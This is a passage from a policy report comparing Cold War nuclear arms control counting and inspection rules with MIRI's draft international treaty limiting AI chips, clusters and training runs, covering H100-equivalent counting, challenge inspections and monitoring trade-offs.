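Undeclared training becomes harder to detect as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in a given time would take about 1,000 two years later, and training it would no longer require a building that satellites could find.

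Public sources leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified held only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and was not running an inspection system, so a government could do much better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

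These estimates mostly assume that owners aren't trying to hide anything. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Developers can also spread a computation over several smaller sites, which the designers of the nuclear monitoring network never had to consider because an explosion happens in one place.

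### Whether chips are easier to find than runs

Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion on the other side of the world. They cannot detect a training run, though they can find a large collection of chips. This suggests that remote detection works better for chips than for training runs, whereas with nuclear weapons it works better for tests than for stockpiled warheads.

The AI half of that claim holds up fairly well. The chips and power supply used for a training run are part of the stock, and they look the same before, during and after the run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's cap over a long weekend without any change visible to a satellite. Daley seems to contradict this by calling a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination. Coordination is better evidence of a run than the other two, since the people involved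 know what they are training and one of them may report it. But such a report is human intelligence, which no network of sensors can guarantee.

Missile silos are large and don't move, so satellites could find them without anyone's cooperation. Warheads were much harder to see. The superpowers could thus detect an important part of each other's arsenals from a distance, as well as large tests. Parties to an AI agreement could detect only big computing sites from a distance, and would have no equivalent of test detection.

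Seismometers record a nuclear test only after it has happened, but a data centre takes months or years to build, so other governments may notice it before any forbidden training run begins. Daley warns that detecting a run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Finding a large undeclared building could give other governments that warning, but they would need to get inside to find out whether its chips were training anything.

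## How arsenals were counted and how chips would be

Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, but not the warheads inside them. An arsenal ceiling therefore needs a counting rule. Between SALT I and New START, negotiators moved from counting silos to counting the warheads on each missile, and most of the changes covered something an earlier rule had missed. A cap on AI chips would need a counting rule too, because one chip may do many times as much computation as another.

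### Launchers under SALT I

SALT I counted launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Satellite images were enough to check the count without inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's checks. The table uses figures from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

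| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Silos and tubes together at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |

A side could build launch tubes beyond its starting level only by dismantling the same number of older launchers, so its combined total could not rise.

The Soviet launcher total was 38 per cent higher than the American one. An American briefing, *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), defended the SALT agreement by arguing that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. Without a freeze, the growing Soviet lead in launchers might soon have threatened the American lead in weapons.

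A country with fewer launchers can still have more warheads if its missiles carry several each. Specialists call these warheads MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. After the main rocket burns out, a small dispenser turns and releases the vehicles one at a time, sending each towards a different target.

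The Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, carried up to three warheads. The United States' 1,054 silos would have held up to 3,162 warheads if each contained a Minuteman III and 1,054 if each contained a single-warhead missile, but the SALT I count would have been the same. Scher and colleagues report that START I's limit of 6,000 warheads required each side to phase out more than 4,000, which implies that each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, including those on bombers, by 1991.

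SALT I did not cause this growth by itself. According to the American briefing, the programme to put MIRVs on the Poseidon submarine missile was already active when the talks began. But the freeze applied to launchers, so both sides could still add warheads. They could also modernise their launchers within set dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

### Whole types under SALT II

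Satellite images cannot show whether the missile in a silo carries one warhead or ten. Flight tests give better evidence, because the other side can watch a missile release its re-entry vehicles. SALT II therefore based its count on tests. Its text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979).

Once a side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even if some carried only one warhead. Likewise, if a side had tested one launcher with a MIRV missile, all launchers of that type counted toward the lower limits for MIRV launchers, except those used for tests and training. The treaty also counted every silo in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, so American analysts did not have to work out which missile each silo held.

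This rule overcounts by design. A side that wanted some launchers to count as single-warhead launchers had to make them visibly different. After the treaty took effect, any new or converted launcher for MIRV missiles would have had to look different from the outside.

SALT II also limited how many warheads a missile could carry. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more re-entry vehicles than it had already tested on that type. The Soviet RS-20 had flown with ten and the American Minuteman III with seven, although the United States promised to keep the Minuteman III at three. A dispensing manoeuvre counted as a warhead even if the missile released nothing, because otherwise a side could have practised aiming at ten targets while releasing only four re-entry vehicles.

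Even with these rules, the launcher limits allowed very large arsenals. SALT II let each side have 820 launchers for land-based MIRV missiles, with no more than ten warheads on any such missile, so those launchers could have held up to 8,200 warheads.

Counting launchers also assumes that each launcher has one missile. SALT II protected this assumption by banning rapid-reload systems for silos and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites. The treaty never entered into force. Both governments agreed to follow it anyway, but that arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s, as Mayhew and colleagues recount.

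### A warhead number for each missile

START I limited warheads directly. Inspectors could not look inside every missile, so the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. An agreed database listed the number for each existing type, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many warheads, whatever it carried. According to the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, a new type counted for the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had tested it with.

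A country might try to lower its total by testing a large missile with only a few warheads. For most new types, START I therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight, which is the weight of the re-entry vehicles, the dispenser and any decoys that a missile can carry:

**minimum number of warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down**

Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms. Dividing 40 percent of the throw-weight by the weight of that vehicle gives 5.3, so the missile counts as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner has tested it with only three. START I also capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes, so that a side could not make up for having fewer warheads by adding unlimited carrying capacity.

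A side could remove warheads from some existing missiles to lower the number assigned to them, but it could take at most 1,250 warheads off the count this way across its whole force. If it removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. Without this rule, a side could have quickly put the removed warheads back.

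The counting rules for bombers were more lenient. The first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted for ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones for eight. Beyond those numbers, each such bomber counted for every cruise missile it was equipped to carry. Other nuclear bombers counted for one warhead each, however many bombs they could carry.

### Loaded warheads under New START

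New START replaced the assigned numbers with a count of the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, as the treaty text in NTI's *New START Treaty* specifies. Glaser calls this method more realistic. A missile that could carry eight warheads but was loaded with four now counted as four. The other side could no longer calculate the total from the number and type of missiles, so it relied on declarations and inspections of individual missiles.

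New START counted each deployed bomber as only one warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). If it had counted the weapons actually on board, a bomber parked without weapons would have counted as zero warheads.

To see how much the counting rule matters, suppose a country has 20 bombers and 100 silos with one missile in each. It has tested the missiles with ten warheads each but loads them with four. Each bomber can carry 20 cruise missiles, the most SALT II allowed on existing American and Soviet types. With the bombers fully loaded, the country has 800 weapons, made up of 400 warheads on the silo missiles and 400 cruise missiles on the bombers.

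| Treaty | How it counts this force | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Missile launchers only | 100 launchers |
| SALT II | Missile launchers and bombers | 120 delivery vehicles |
| START I, with the rule for American bombers | 10 warheads per missile and 10 per bomber | 1,200 warheads |
| New START | 4 warheads per missile and 1 per bomber | 420 warheads |

The START I counting rule gives a total one and a half times the force's real size, while the New START rule gives about half the real size. Switching from the first rule to the second would lower a country's total by 65 per cent without it giving up any weapons.

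In 2010, the US government's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* described the new warhead limit as 74 per cent below START I's and 30 per cent below the 2002 Moscow Treaty's. A critic, in New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, replied that the Moscow Treaty had set a range, and that a country already near the bottom of it would have to remove only about 150 warheads, or less than nine per cent. Because of the bomber rule, it might not have to remove any.

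The critic was right that the limit did not guarantee a fall in the number of weapons. In this example, each time a side took one warhead off a missile and added a bomber, its counted total stayed the same but its real total could rise by 19. The separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers restricted how many times a side could do this.

### Why zero is easier to check

The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles to reach the INF Treaty's limit of zero. After the deadline, one banned missile anywhere was enough to prove a violation. Under a ceiling of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, finding one missile doesn't prove a violation unless inspectors also know how many other missiles and bombers the country has deployed.

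A ban also avoids many disputes over counting. Negotiators don't have to decide how many warheads a banned missile represents or whether a stored one counts, but they still have to define which missiles are banned. The INF Treaty allowed missiles with longer ranges than those it banned, so inspectors at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk used an X-ray machine to confirm that the factory was making only permitted ones.

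Inspectors may also need less secret information to show that something is absent than to count it. In 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research ran a mock inspection at a former Swiss military site to test ways of confirming that a site holds no nuclear weapons. According to Glaser, the inspectors measured neutrons and gamma rays but recorded no detailed spectra, which might have revealed a weapon's design.

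None of this makes a hidden missile easier to find. Zero is easier to check mainly because inspectors know what a discovery means.

A ban on all AI chips would be far more disruptive than the INF Treaty because so many businesses use the chips. But MIRI's draft does set a limit of zero for one category, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. An inspector who found such a cluster could recognise a violation without knowing how many chips the country had in total.

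### The H100-equivalent

MIRI's draft measures a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice that fast counts as two.

Chips also work with numbers of different lengths, so the draft offers a second way to calculate the unit:

**processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

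For the H100, this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The chip can do about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, and 1,978 × 8 gives the same result. The result therefore doesn't rise when a chip runs faster only because it is using shorter numbers.

This unit resembles the warhead numbers in START I. Each type of chip has a fixed value based on what it can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. The value is easier to establish for commercial chips than it was for missiles, because manufacturers publish top speeds and other countries can buy a chip and test it. It would be harder for a chip that a company or government designed and kept for its own use.

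Deciding what counts as an AI chip is harder. The draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and it includes hardware designed for other purposes if people can use it effectively for AI. SALT II had a similar problem with aircraft. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of a type the treaty listed as heavy bombers, and it agreed to alter them so that outsiders could see they could not serve as bombers. Chip inspectors could not rely on a visible difference like this, because the same chip can be used for graphics or AI.

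### The cluster rule

In the version by Scher and colleagues, a group of chips must be in a declared facility if it exceeds either of two limits:

- computing speed equal to 16 H100s
- memory equal to 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes

The rule also has to define what makes chips a group. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has connected them to work on the same task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so home users are unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

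Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building puts them over it. One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server has 72 chips and is far over the limit. The 1974 threshold treaty needed a comparable definition for explosions close together, but that definition only had to cover a fraction of a second. Chips can remain a cluster for years, and their owner can reconnect them at any time.

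The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. A model and the data needed to update its weights take up memory during training, so a site with less memory can train only a smaller model or part of a larger one. Eight chips with the speed of an H100 but twice its memory would reach the memory limit, and a ninth would exceed it, even though nine would be well below the speed limit.

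Article II of the earlier version, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits speed but not memory. A note there says that 16 H100-equivalents is twice the amount the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues think negotiators may eventually have to lower the limit to eight.

Broken, surplus and retired chips still count under the draft until officials certify that the owner has destroyed them. Otherwise, a country could report working chips as broken and keep them outside monitored facilities. The rule also requires countries to account for broken chips that technicians might repair.

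Nuclear treaties used the same approach. SALT II counted weapons in storage or under repair until their owner dismantled them by an agreed procedure. Under START I, a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty. The two sides could agree on exceptions in advance. For example, SALT II left out 177 old American launchers that were already partly dismantled.

### From a stock of chips to a training run

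The limit of 16 H100-equivalents restricts a stock, but Scher and colleagues chose it partly for its effect on training runs. They assume that a developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and achieves half of each chip's top speed. Sixteen H100s then perform

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

At this speed, 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10²⁴ takes two years, as mentioned earlier.

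These times depend on the length of the numbers because the draft counts operations differently for clusters and training runs. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one toward the size of a cluster, but the same toward the total for a training run. Chips that do more operations per second with shorter numbers therefore reach the training cap sooner, without making the cluster count as larger.

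The next table applies both rules to a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents running at half its top speed. The last row is for newer chips that, unlike the H100, double their speed again with 4-bit numbers.

| Length of numbers | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (cap for existing models) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (cap for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
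| 8 bits | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 4 bits | 4 days | 37 days | 1 year |

An operation on 4-bit numbers may contribute less to training than one on 16-bit numbers, so the last row may overstate what the developer gains. Even so, the table shows that a developer with an unmonitored cluster would need at least a year to exceed the cap for new models, but could exceed the cap on further training of existing models in a few months or less. Lowering the cluster limit to eight H100-equivalents would double all the times in the table, but better training methods would weaken the rule.

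### What would play the part of multiple warheads

MIRVs let the superpowers add warheads without adding launchers. A cap on the number of chips would have the same weakness as SALT I, because a company could comply and still get more computation by replacing its old chips with ones that are three times as fast. Chipmakers would develop faster chips even without a cap, because customers want them.

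The proposals that give figures for chips already avoid this mistake by measuring speed, but speed is only one factor in how useful a chip is for training.

| Change to the chips | Effect on the count in MIRI's draft | Closest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Higher speed | Raises the count in proportion | START I's warhead number for each missile type |
| More memory | Counts toward the separate memory limit | START I's separate cap on throw-weight |
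| Faster links between chips | None, once the chips already form one cluster | SALT II's rule that one test counts for the whole type |
| Shorter numbers | None, if speed only rises in proportion | START I's use of the highest number tested |
| Speed reduced by software | The draft sets no specific rule | START I's rule on destroying the old warhead platform |

Faster links between chips are probably the largest gap in a count based on processing speed. If better links let chips run at 50 per cent of their top speed instead of 25, the same chips would do twice as much training, much as a second warhead doubles what a missile can deliver. Nvidia's H800 has slower links than the H100 but still counts as one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues accept that features such as memory matter but think processing speed matters more.

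SALT II offers one way to close this gap. If any owner had connected a chip through a fast network, every chip of that type could count at the higher value. To get a lower value, an owner would have to use a version that could not be connected in the same way. Negotiators would also have to decide when a modified chip became a new type. For land-based missiles, SALT II set the threshold at a difference of more than five per cent in measurements such as length or launch weight.

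The gap for shorter numbers is easier to close. START I counted a new missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. A chip treaty could likewise rate each chip by its highest number of operations per second across all number lengths. The stock limit and the training cap would then treat short numbers in the same way.

START I's rule on removed warheads suggests that a chip its owner has slowed with software should still count at full value, because the owner may be able to restore its speed as easily as a crew could put warheads back on an unaltered missile. The chip should count for less only after a physical change that nobody can readily reverse.

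Most of these rules overcount by design, and overcounting would do more harm with chips than it did with missiles. A missile that counted as ten warheads but carried four reduced the number of other weapons its owner could deploy. Under a ceiling on chips, overcounting could leave hospitals and businesses with less computing power than the agreement was meant to allow. Counting only what each chip does, as New START counted the warheads on each missile, would reduce that harm, but inspectors would need to know much more about what the chips were running.

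## Routine inspections and challenge inspections

A counting rule sets what each side must declare, but the other side must be able to check it. Arms control treaties use two kinds of inspection. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site and compare what they find with what its owner reported. In a challenge inspection, they visit a place where someone suspects a violation. The INF and START treaties relied mainly on routine inspections. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for challenge inspections because a country would not declare a banned test.

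### Counting missiles at declared sites

Glaser counts about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty between 1988 and 2001. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched crews destroy them, confirmed that sites had closed, and came back at short notice to check that nothing had returned.

The United States and the Soviet Union also kept a permanent watch on one factory in each other's territory. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh large vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the vehicles or the factory, Scher and colleagues note. The Americans could therefore learn whether a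 banned missile was leaving without learning how the plant built the permitted ones.

New START counted the warheads on individual missiles, so its inspectors had to get closer. Its protocol allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots. An inspection of a missile base went roughly like this:

1. Each side regularly sent the other a database of its weapons and their locations. Every missile had a unique identifier.
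2. The inspecting side announced a visit a day or two ahead, but named the base only after its team had landed.
3. The base stopped moving missiles in or out, and its staff told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
4. The inspectors chose one missile. The crew opened it, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.

Because of the identifiers, a single discrepancy would have been evidence of a violation, even if nobody had counted the whole arsenal. Examples include a missile missing from the database or the same identifier appearing at two bases.

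Opening one missile per visit becomes a stronger check as visits accumulate. If a country secretly put extra warheads on some of its missiles, and inspectors opened ten missiles a year at random, each one would give them another chance to find the violation.

| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of finding one within a year | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
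| 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Cheating on one missile in a hundred would probably go unnoticed for years, but it would bring little military advantage. Cheating on a scale that mattered would be very risky.

### Inspecting the site of a suspected test

Under the test ban treaty, a request for an inspection must rest on data from the international monitoring network, technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or both (CTBTO, 2023). A tip from an informant would not be enough. The request must also estimate the event's time, position and depth. The treaty then sets a tight schedule.

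| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The organisation's director-general forwards the request to the accused state | 6 hours after the request |
| The accused state explains the event | 72 hours after the director-general asks |
| The Executive Council votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors reach the country | 6 days after the request |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
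| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or 130 with an extension |

The council needs 30 votes to approve an inspection. It has 51 members, according to the treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining or staying away. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it, so the accused state's friends have their best chance to protect it before the inspectors arrive.

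The inspectors may search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The team may have at most 40 people, except during drilling, and cannot include citizens of the accusing or accused state. A team of 40 searching the largest allowed area would have about 25 square kilometres per person. The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods and need a separate vote before they can drill.

The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets unrelated to a nuclear test. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations and can suspend the accuser's right to make further requests.

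On-site inspections have to happen quickly because aftershocks become less frequent every day and some of the radioactive elements that would prove a nuclear explosion soon decay, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection*.

No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force. The United States made its public accusation about the June 2020 event in China more than five years later, when most of this short-lived evidence would have been gone. The treaty's timetable could have helped only if the treaty had been in force in 2020.

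### Three inspections or seven

The treaty sets no annual quota, although a state need not accept two inspections at once. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was one obstacle to a complete ban. Daley notes that the two sides had also not agreed on inspection procedures or treaty language, so a compromise of five would not have produced a treaty by itself.

An example shows how much the quota depended on seismology. Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test and seven have a 31 per cent chance. Now suppose seismologists can narrow the list to ten tremors, five of which are the tests. Three inspections then have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven are certain to do so.

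In this example, better seismology helps far more than four extra inspections. The example assumes that an inspector who reaches the right place will recognise a test.

### A challenge procedure that nobody has used

Challenge inspections are easier to start under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the test ban, where supporters of an inspection have to collect votes for it. Article IX of the convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the convention's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

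No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. A government that accuses another has to reveal some of its evidence, and it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to demand these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. This would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because the most likely violators include the great powers.

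One proposal is to let unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove the diplomatic obstacle, but the triggers would produce false alarms. If an agency monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, it would have 120 false alarms a year to investigate. The triggers would also miss undeclared data centres that the agency was not monitoring.

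### What an inspection gives away

The 1963 dispute was partly about spying. According to Daley, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control by a general version of this problem. An inspection has to reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if

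**access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the inspected state can tolerate**

Verifying limits on missile silos requires little on-site access, because satellites can do much of the monitoring. Biological weapons are much harder to verify. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector would need access to the whole plant and might learn commercial secrets in the process. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, which Daley attributes both to this difficulty and to disputes over defence research and export controls.

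He places AI data centres between these cases. The buildings are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, train a model or analyse intelligence. An inspector trying to measure a training run could also learn which sites do military work, where a country's computing bottlenecks are, and how a company organises its training.

### When better monitoring reveals more

Daley argued in August 2026 that better technology could make this trade-off harder in the case of AI. Better analysis lets a monitor detect cheating with less data, but it also lets the monitor infer more from whatever data it gets. Even a series of reports giving only the total use of a group of chips could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to worry about what a rival's future AI systems might extract from data collected today.

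He describes a cycle in which a state that fears these inferences supplies less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the state's fear.

Better analysis lowers both the access inspectors need and the access a state can tolerate. If the access a state can tolerate falls faster, an agreement becomes harder to reach. Daley measures neither, so he shows how this could happen but not that it will. He also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a short lead in AI to give it lasting dominance might refuse monitoring even if inspectors could learn only about its AI progress.

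His main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring equipment itself should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so the inspected state does not have to rely on inspectors to ignore what they see. Before using a system, the parties would test how much information it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other information. The inspected state could then check what the system had collected, stored and passed on.

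Nuclear inspections have used simple methods to limit what inspectors see. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their shape, and at the Votkinsk missile factory they checked what came out of the gate without going in. These methods worked because the inspectors needed only a number or a size. The size of a training run is also a number, but producing a trustworthy figure may require access to the code, data and chips that the developer wants to protect.

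Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he acknowledges that nobody has shown the approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also acknowledges that it cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the permitted data with what they learn elsewhere. He expects his proposal to slow the cycle rather than end it.

### Counting the chips in a data centre

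A routine inspection of a chip stock could work much like a New START inspection. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would have each country register the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could visit a data centre, choose racks at random and compare the serial numbers with the register.

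Nuclear inspectors also work from lists. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's methods with possible versions for AI. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a site. The equivalent for a data centre would be a confidential list of hardware, which inspectors could check with simple arithmetic:

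**chips at the last count + arrivals − departures = chips at this count**

Nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement errors when they weigh material. Chips come in whole numbers, so any difference needs an explanation.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the chips in a hall of 10,000 were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one gap. Inspectors would need a larger sample if the owner had removed whole servers, because the gaps would be concentrated in a few places. Krawec still thinks hardware lists would be hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the power to demand them.

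Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so both versions of MIRI's draft require continuous monitoring at declared data centres. This is closer to the permanent watch at Votkinsk than to New START's 18 visits. Cameras would supplement power measurements and reruns of declared work. If these methods could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The versions differ in some details. In the website version, declared work would be rerun at the international agency's own facility, so the owner's code and data would have to leave the building. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the agreement's technical body coordinates the reruns, but the location is not specified. This version also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and relies more on automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues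 acknowledge that some countries might think this unequal treatment unfair.

### Looking for a computation that has finished

An underground nuclear test leaves broken rock, aftershocks and radioactive material, while a training run leaves very little. The chips' memory soon fills with other data. The best evidence would be the model itself, the developer's records or the people who did the work, but the owner can delete the records and keep the model elsewhere.

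An inspection after a suspected run is useful mainly where reliable logs already exist, since inspectors cannot rerun a computation that nobody recorded. At a declared data centre, checking a past run therefore depends on the routine monitoring in place at the time.

Challenge inspections would matter most at undeclared sites. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website allows one if a majority of its 15-member council approves. The host country must give access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change that limit. The version by Scher and colleagues also lists challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips.

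The 24-hour limit makes sense given how fast a large cluster works. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the six days that the test ban treaty gives inspectors to arrive, which is twice MIRI's training cap. In 24 hours they could reach about a third of the cap. But the website draft's article on challenge inspections sets no deadline for the council's vote, so a slow vote could use up the time saved by the short notice.

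Twenty inspections a year might be enough for large sites but not for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million chips could be unaccounted for. That many would fill 62,500 clusters of 16, which inspectors could find only with good tips. The draft allows for this by accepting any credible information as grounds for an inspection, including reports from whistleblowers, whom it protects from retaliation. Requiring technical evidence, as the test ban treaty does, would work poorly here because the people involved in a hidden training run may be the only ones who can reveal it.

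The chip limit also solves part of the evidence problem, because an undeclared cluster above the limit violates MIRI's draft whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Challenge inspections would probably enforce the chip limit much better than the training limit.

### Who would inspect

At a research event linked to Uppsala University in April 2026, two groups used a database of past treaties to study inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more than two parties, international organisations supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. These organisations used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did.

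The two MIRI drafts, one led by two powers and the other by an agency, fit this pattern. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer an agency because hundreds of countries cannot easily inspect one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

They incorrectly report that every promise not to interfere with another state's satellites and sensors appears in a two-party treaty, and conclude that a similar promise in a wider AI treaty would be new. Article IV of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which is open to all states, contains such a promise. The treaty is not in force, but negotiators for an AI treaty could still copy its wording.

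*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates the strength of verification in 31 agreements on a 100-point scale, using features such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties with many members tended to have weaker verification, even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

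The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, which measure what inspectors were allowed to do rather than how much cheating they caught. Wan and colleagues expect reporting rules and inspection triggers to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. If they are right, governments may find the checks needed for a training cap especially hard to accept.

Staffing would also be difficult. If every site needed 30 inspectors, as Votkinsk did, 100 data centres would need 3,000. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They put an international inspector's salary at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 or more.

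### Inspectors in private buildings

Most large data centres belong to companies rather than governments, unlike missile bases, but there are precedents for long-term inspection of private property. The Hercules plant in Utah accepted Soviet inspectors for years. Scher and colleagues also mention American nuclear power stations, which each have two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without an inspector present. The power stations and slaughterhouses admit inspectors from their own government, which is easier to accept than admitting a rival's.

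The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of commercial chemical plants and uses "managed access" to protect their secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host government must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, it must try to show compliance in another way. The test ban treaty contains a similar exception for constitutional rules. In the United States, the government must get a warrant if the owner of a chemical plant refuses to admit the inspectors.

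Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a plant remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre, where inspectors need to know what the computers have been doing. An AI agreement would need rules that let inspectors learn the size of a computation without seeing its contents, and the convention offers no model for that.

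Another approach is to verify compliance without sending inspectors into the building. Under START I, when one side asked, the other had to open the roofs of its shelters for truck-mounted missiles and leave the launchers in view so that they could be counted by satellite. This would not work for data centres, because satellite images cannot show a chip's serial number or what it is computing.

Glaser describes remote inspections in which the host's staff walk through the site with a camera or scanner while inspectors direct them from elsewhere. Researchers have also tested a walking robot that reads identification codes. The host can leave sensitive objects out of the scan, and a remote inspection costs less than an on-site visit. This might work well for checking serial numbers in a data centre, but inspectors would have to be sure that the pictures were live, came from the right building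 and had not been altered on the way.

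## Advance notice and shared data

Inspectors can do more when they know what to expect and have records to compare with what they find. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to announce missile launches and nuclear tests in advance, and later to share measurements from their missiles in flight. A training cap would depend even more on notice and records than the nuclear treaties did, because a finished training run leaves little evidence.

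### Announcing missile launches

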